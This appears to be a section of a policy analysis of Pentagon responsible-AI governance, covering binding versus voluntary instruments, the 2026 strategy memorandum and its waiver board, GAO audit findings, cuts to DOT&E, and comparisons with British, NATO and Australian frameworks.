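A developer's written warning, a model card or a SHIELD assessment protects people only if someone in the armed forces has to act on it. Most of the tools the Pentagon borrowed from civilian practice are voluntary. The older rules on testing and weapons approval are binding, but Congress wrote only some of them, and the Pentagon can change or waive most of the others.

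### From statute to voluntary toolkit

| Instrument | Force | Who can set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| Acts of Congress on operational testing and on assessing AI models | Statute | Congress, apart from exceptions written into the law |
| NSPM-11 | Presidential order to agencies | The president |
| Directive 3000.09 and the manual on testing AI-enabled systems | Pentagon policy, binding on its staff | The Pentagon's leaders |
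| Ethical principles (2020) and RAI tenets (2021) | Memoranda from the Pentagon's leaders | Their successors |
| MIL-STD-882E, audit rights, "any lawful use" | Binding on a supplier once they are in its contract | The parties to the contract |
| RAI Toolkit, DAGR, NIST AI RMF, IEEE 7000, model cards | Voluntary | The project team |

Under federal law, a major weapon programme can't move to full production until it has finished operational testing and DOT&E has reported the results to Congress. A small purchase of cheap attack drones may fall outside that law. NSPM-11 covers far more systems, but it includes the usual clause that it creates no right enforceable in court, so a family harmed by a badly tested model couldn't sue under it.

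The tenets are even less binding. The deputy secretary of defense issued these six guidelines in May 2021 to put the ethical principles into practice. They cover matters such as oversight, monitoring and work with allies. In NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed a Government Accountability Office (GAO) review of the tenets, describes them as a memo that the department has signalled people should follow, and "not a department instruction".

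The Pentagon has been slow to write anything firmer. It was supposed to issue a directive on the CDAO's powers by June 2022. The DoD Inspector General (2024) evaluated how the CDAO governs AI and found that this directive and a more detailed instruction were still drafts two years later. Officials blamed the amount of coordination the directive needed and a shortage of staff to publish policy. The Pentagon has since issued the directive.

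A programme manager responsible for the recognition aid on the unarmed surveillance drone may therefore skip nearly everything in the toolkit, including the Statements of Concern, the data card and the DAGR score. The aid is supposed to conform to the ethical principles, but no rule specifies how to demonstrate this. It still needs permission to run on a military network and must undergo whatever tests its procurement route requires.

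The manager of the tank-hunting drone must put it through a legal review, realistic tests and, unless there is a waiver, two senior reviews. The civilian-derived part of the rule also requires the drone to be consistent with the ethical principles, but the manager can show this without using the toolkit.

A voluntary tool becomes compulsory when a contract requires it. For example, a supplier has to produce a model card if the contract lists one as a deliverable. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects NSPM-11's four policy headings, one of which is assurance, to become contract requirements in the same way. That would probably matter more to suppliers than the toolkit has.

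### What "responsible AI" meant in January 2026

Hegseth's strategy memorandum of 9 January (Department of War, 2026) deals with responsible AI in one paragraph, under a heading that calls for "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". It requires the models the Pentagon uses to be free of ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers and of usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. It gave the CDAO 90 days to write benchmarks for "model objectivity", which were to become a primary criterion in purchases.

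Both conditions describe a product when it is bought. In the 2022 pathway, the same term covered design, testing, use and monitoring throughout a system's life. A chatbot could meet both new conditions and still omit the word "no" from an intelligence summary. The drone's recognition model would meet the first condition almost automatically because it answers no questions, and its errors over snow would not affect whether it met either condition.

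Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) pointed out that the strategy omits the ethical use of AI, and warned that commanders might be confused because Hegseth had neither repeated nor rescinded a long-standing preference for "meaningful human control". The American rule, Directive 3000.09, actually requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the strategy left it in force. But the worry is reasonable, because Hegseth also ordered the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum. That order may be one reason the CDAO had dropped "ethical considerations" from its description of the toolkit by August.

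The "equitable" principle looks especially vulnerable, because a cautious manager might drop any test with "bias" in its name. That could include tests that have nothing to do with ideology, such as a comparison of how often the aid misidentifies tractors in two provinces.

### The board that can waive requirements

In the same memorandum, Hegseth told the under secretary for research and engineering to establish a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive non-statutory requirements. His list of "blockers" included permissions to operate software, test and evaluation, certification, and contracting.

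The board can't waive an act of Congress, and presumably can't waive a presidential order. Its authority, read literally, covers most of the other requirements, including the testing manual, with its rules on poisoned data and hidden test sets, Directive 3000.09, with its paragraphs on ethics, and even the legal review of new weapons. The law of war binds American forces, but the United States has not joined the treaty that requires such reviews, so the review is Pentagon policy. Hegseth named neither the legal review nor the directive as a blocker, and the directive has its own waiver procedure, so the board may never act on either.

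SHIELD and DAGR are voluntary, so teams don't need a waiver to skip them, and the board makes little formal difference to either. Its indirect effect could be larger. If the board waived the flight over snow, the team could still fill in the form but would have no operational evidence to attach.

The CDAO, which writes guidance on responsible AI, also now reports to a different official. It reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published on 14 October 2026. The Pentagon then placed it under the under secretary who was later told to set up the board. That official is charged with removing barriers and is also one of the three approvers in the first senior review of an autonomous weapon.

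Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly on AI "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying that the Pentagon now treats barriers to testing and contracting as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". Under Secretary Emil Michael argued in GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* that the department had never used AI to its full potential.

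Some barriers are worth waiving. Suppose the Navy spends eight weeks checking a logistics program before approving it for its networks. Waiving the Army's repeat of the same checks would save eight weeks and lose almost no evidence. But the board could also waive a drone's only trial against jamming by an opposing force. Hegseth's memorandum has no rule for distinguishing these cases, and no list of the board's waivers seems to be public.

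The measures of success also favour speed. The CDAO has to track projects' deployment speed, cycle time, number of users and effect on missions. None of the named measures counts failures. A team that skips a test improves its speed score immediately, but the errors the test would have caught may show up months later as a weaker "mission impact", and only if someone traces them.

Hegseth also wants users to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. To run 300 trials on each of 40 tasks in that time, testers would have to complete 400 a day. If each answer took five minutes to mark, marking would occupy four or five people full time. That is feasible for report summaries, but it leaves very little time for a red team to try several styles of attack, or for engineers to fix the problems they find.

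### A pull back towards civilian rules

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets NSPM-11 as part of the same shift from prioritising cautious governance to prioritising adoption. The memorandum supports that interpretation, since it attributes "undue bureaucracy" to earlier administrations and rescinded the 2024 national security memorandum on AI.

However, the White House also ordered its budget office (OMB) and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for military and classified networks, to write a policy within 90 days on governing AI in those systems. The policy should "maximize consistency" with civilian rules such as OMB's memorandum M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate".

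OMB's April 2025 memo M-25-21 is stricter than anything in the RAI Toolkit. It applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety, but it exempts national security systems. A civilian agency must test a high-impact system before using it, write an impact assessment, monitor the system, train its operators and provide human oversight. If the system does not meet these requirements, the agency must stop using it or obtain a waiver.

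If the new policy copied those requirements, the team behind the recognition aid would have to do much of what SHIELD now only recommends. The administration, which dismissed responsible AI as idealism, would then have made the civilian approach more binding in defence than its predecessors' toolkit did. But the phrase "to the extent appropriate" leaves plenty of room to avoid this, and the policy, due on 3 September, does not seem to be public. Military exemptions from civilian rules are also well established. GAO noted in a review of generative AI that the Pentagon, unlike other departments, does not have to submit an inventory of its AI uses.

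### What auditors found

GAO's October 2026 audit is the best public evidence on practice. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Cyber Command, about one AI project each. Automatic target recognition and AI agents were among the projects.

Four of the ten officials who replied said that none of their project's requirements matched the RAI tenets, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Seven expected their system's outputs to be monitored continuously after deployment, and three didn't know. Six had identified operational risks and four had not. NPR emphasised the six, but the four that had not are probably more worrying, because it is hard to imagine a military AI project with no operational risks. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain this.

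Written provisions for oversight were more developed. Nine of the ten had set up an oversight body in their guidance or begun to, and seven had taken steps towards carrying out oversight.

In September 2026, the CDAO's website still carried a promise that the department does not develop or deploy AI "unless they are aligned" with its ethical principles. The survey answers raise doubts about that promise but don't disprove it, because a system can satisfy a principle that its requirements never mention. In four of the ten projects, however, the testers would have had no requirement about the tenets to verify.

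The survey's sample is small, and the answers came from people involved in the projects. CDAO officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026, and they thought the true number was higher, so the survey covered less than 3 per cent of the department's AI uses. It ran from June to August 2025, before the January 2026 strategy, so it can serve as a baseline for judging the strategy's effect if someone repeats it.

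The audit explains more clearly why the framework has had trouble spreading. The Responsible AI Working Council, the department's permanent forum for this work, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including the toolkit for generative AI. During the gap, Air Force officials building their own oversight system had difficulty learning about other organisations' practices, and Joint Staff officials struggled to coordinate work from the 2022 pathway. The council still has no charter. As of April 2026, nearly four years after the pathway came out, 29 of its 64 lines of effort were unfinished.

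The CDAO is also short of responsible AI staff. A 2023 memo authorised ten positions, including one for an ethicist, but only three were filled by February 2026. CDAO officials thought the office was unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage, but had carried out neither by 22 October.

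Practitioners' complaints are more specific. A Marine Corps official wrote that responsible AI tools were unavailable in the classified environment, where much targeting work takes place. An Air Force official wrote that the data and algorithms in companies' proprietary models were not transparent. A team using such a model may be unable to answer the toolkit's questions on training data. Officials also told the auditors that they wanted more access to people who know the guidelines.

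GAO found in 2022 that the Pentagon's nine AI strategies and plans did not fully describe the risks of adopting AI, and that the Pentagon's AI inventory left out classified work. A later audit recommended a timetable for defining who belongs to the AI workforce, and in September 2025 GAO was still waiting for a progress update. The DoD Inspector General originally planned to evaluate how the CDAO buys and develops AI, but focused on the missing policies instead.

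### Has the toolkit prevented any failures?

No public study seems to have measured whether responsible AI assessments reduce failures in military systems. There also seems to be no public example of a programme that changed its design or stopped because of such an assessment. Such cases may well exist but go unreported, since a team has little reason to announce that it abandoned a bad idea.

The Pentagon has not published even basic figures such as how many teams have completed a SHIELD assessment. It does count its chatbot users, and an official told GovCIO that GenAI.mil had attracted more than 800,000 within about a month of its launch.

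Measuring the toolkit's effect on serious failures would be hard even with full cooperation. Suppose one project in ten has a serious failure in its first year, and the toolkit halves that rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers would need about 430 projects with the toolkit and 430 without it. That is more than twice the number of AI uses the Pentagon had reported.

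An earlier outcome, such as whether a team finds a major fault in its data before signing a contract, would be easier to measure. If the toolkit raised the share of teams that do so from 20 to 40 per cent, about 80 projects in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The Pentagon could run that study by giving some teams help with the toolkit a few months before others. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) urged federal agencies to collect and apply lessons from their AI purchases, and records of those lessons would supply much of the data.

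### Fewer people to oversee testing

The civilian-derived framework lacks staff, and DOT&E, the main independent check in the older system, has been shrinking. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support. He cited a review that had found some of the office's functions redundant or not required by law, and expected to save more than $300 million a year.

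That cut did not include the services' own test organisations, which fly the drones and record the results. But with half the staff, DOT&E can review fewer of their test plans, or the same number less closely. A weak plan for the tank-hunting drone, such as one with no trials under jamming, would be more likely to be approved.

The administration then proposed cutting DOT&E's budget by two-thirds for fiscal year 2027. Congress's response was mixed as of early December. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would give the office more to do, but it is a policy bill and would not provide the money, which comes through a separate appropriations bill. No final decision on the cut seems to be public.

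The law protects the office's existence and main duties, so the Barrier Removal Board can't waive them. The law gives much less protection to the office's staffing levels.

### Britain, NATO and Australia

| | Britain: JSP 936 | NATO: principles of responsible use | Australia: policy of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it borrowed | Ethical principles developed with a civilian data-ethics body; operational design domains from self-driving cars | Principles close to the Pentagon's, with lawfulness and explainability added | Values-based principles and controls in proportion to risk |
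| What is mandatory | Part 1, for everyone in defence who works on AI | A political commitment by members, with no penalty | Lawfulness, the principles and the controls |
| Who signs | Senior officials, at a level that depends on the ethical risk | Each member, for its own systems | Lawyers review new weapons; no published standard for commanders using AI advice |
| Known results | No public audit of its effects | No public certificate for a weapon | Too recent to judge |

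Britain went furthest in making a borrowed framework compulsory. JSP 936 is Ministry of Defence policy, not an act of Parliament, but staff must follow the direction in its first part. Each major part of the ministry has to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and projects with greater ethical risks need more senior approval. A British manager with a recognition aid like the one on the surveillance drone therefore can't skip the ethical assessment, whereas an American manager can skip SHIELD. The requirement is little evidence that the British aid would work better in snow, because a compulsory form can be filled in as carelessly as a voluntary one. Nobody has published a British equivalent of the GAO survey.

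NATO adopted its principles in October 2021 and revised its AI strategy in July 2024. In February 2023, its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI, due by the end of that year. A certificate could save a supplier from proving the same thing to 32 governments. It would help much less with a weapon, because each ally conducts its own legal review and may fight in different conditions. For example, tests in Norwegian snow are poor evidence of how a weapon would perform in a desert.

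Australia's defence researchers published a practical method in 2021, before the country had a policy. It included a checklist, a risk matrix and a template for a legal and ethical plan, but they were published as research, not as official requirements. The policy that followed in March 2026 made lawfulness, adherence to the principles and proportionate controls compulsory. According to an article in The Cove, neither the policy nor published Australian doctrine yet defines the standard for a commander who approves a strike on an AI recommendation.

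The gap matters most in a coalition. The same article compares the wording used by Australia's partners, which is "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the United States, "appropriate human oversight" in Britain, and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in NATO. The underlying law of war is the same, but each phrase implies different procedures, training and records. An Australian commander who uses an American targeting tool in practice works to the standard the Americans built into it. Australia also did not join the 42 states that called for "meaningful human control" at the UN talks on autonomous weapons in September 2025.

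The article proposes procedures that a unit could try without waiting for doctrine. Before a strike, the operator would read out the recommendation, the confidence score, the name of the model and the origin of its data, and the commander would acknowledge each one. A flag would mark recommendations from a partner's model or a recently updated one, and riskier strikes would need a second officer's approval. The article also suggests that Australia consider when an update to decision-support software should trigger a new legal review, a question that Directive 3000.09 addresses only for weapons. These ideas are sensible, but nobody has yet reported a trial of them. An Australian operator could read out the origin of an American model's data only if the American team had recorded and shared it, and the toolkit's data card is voluntary.
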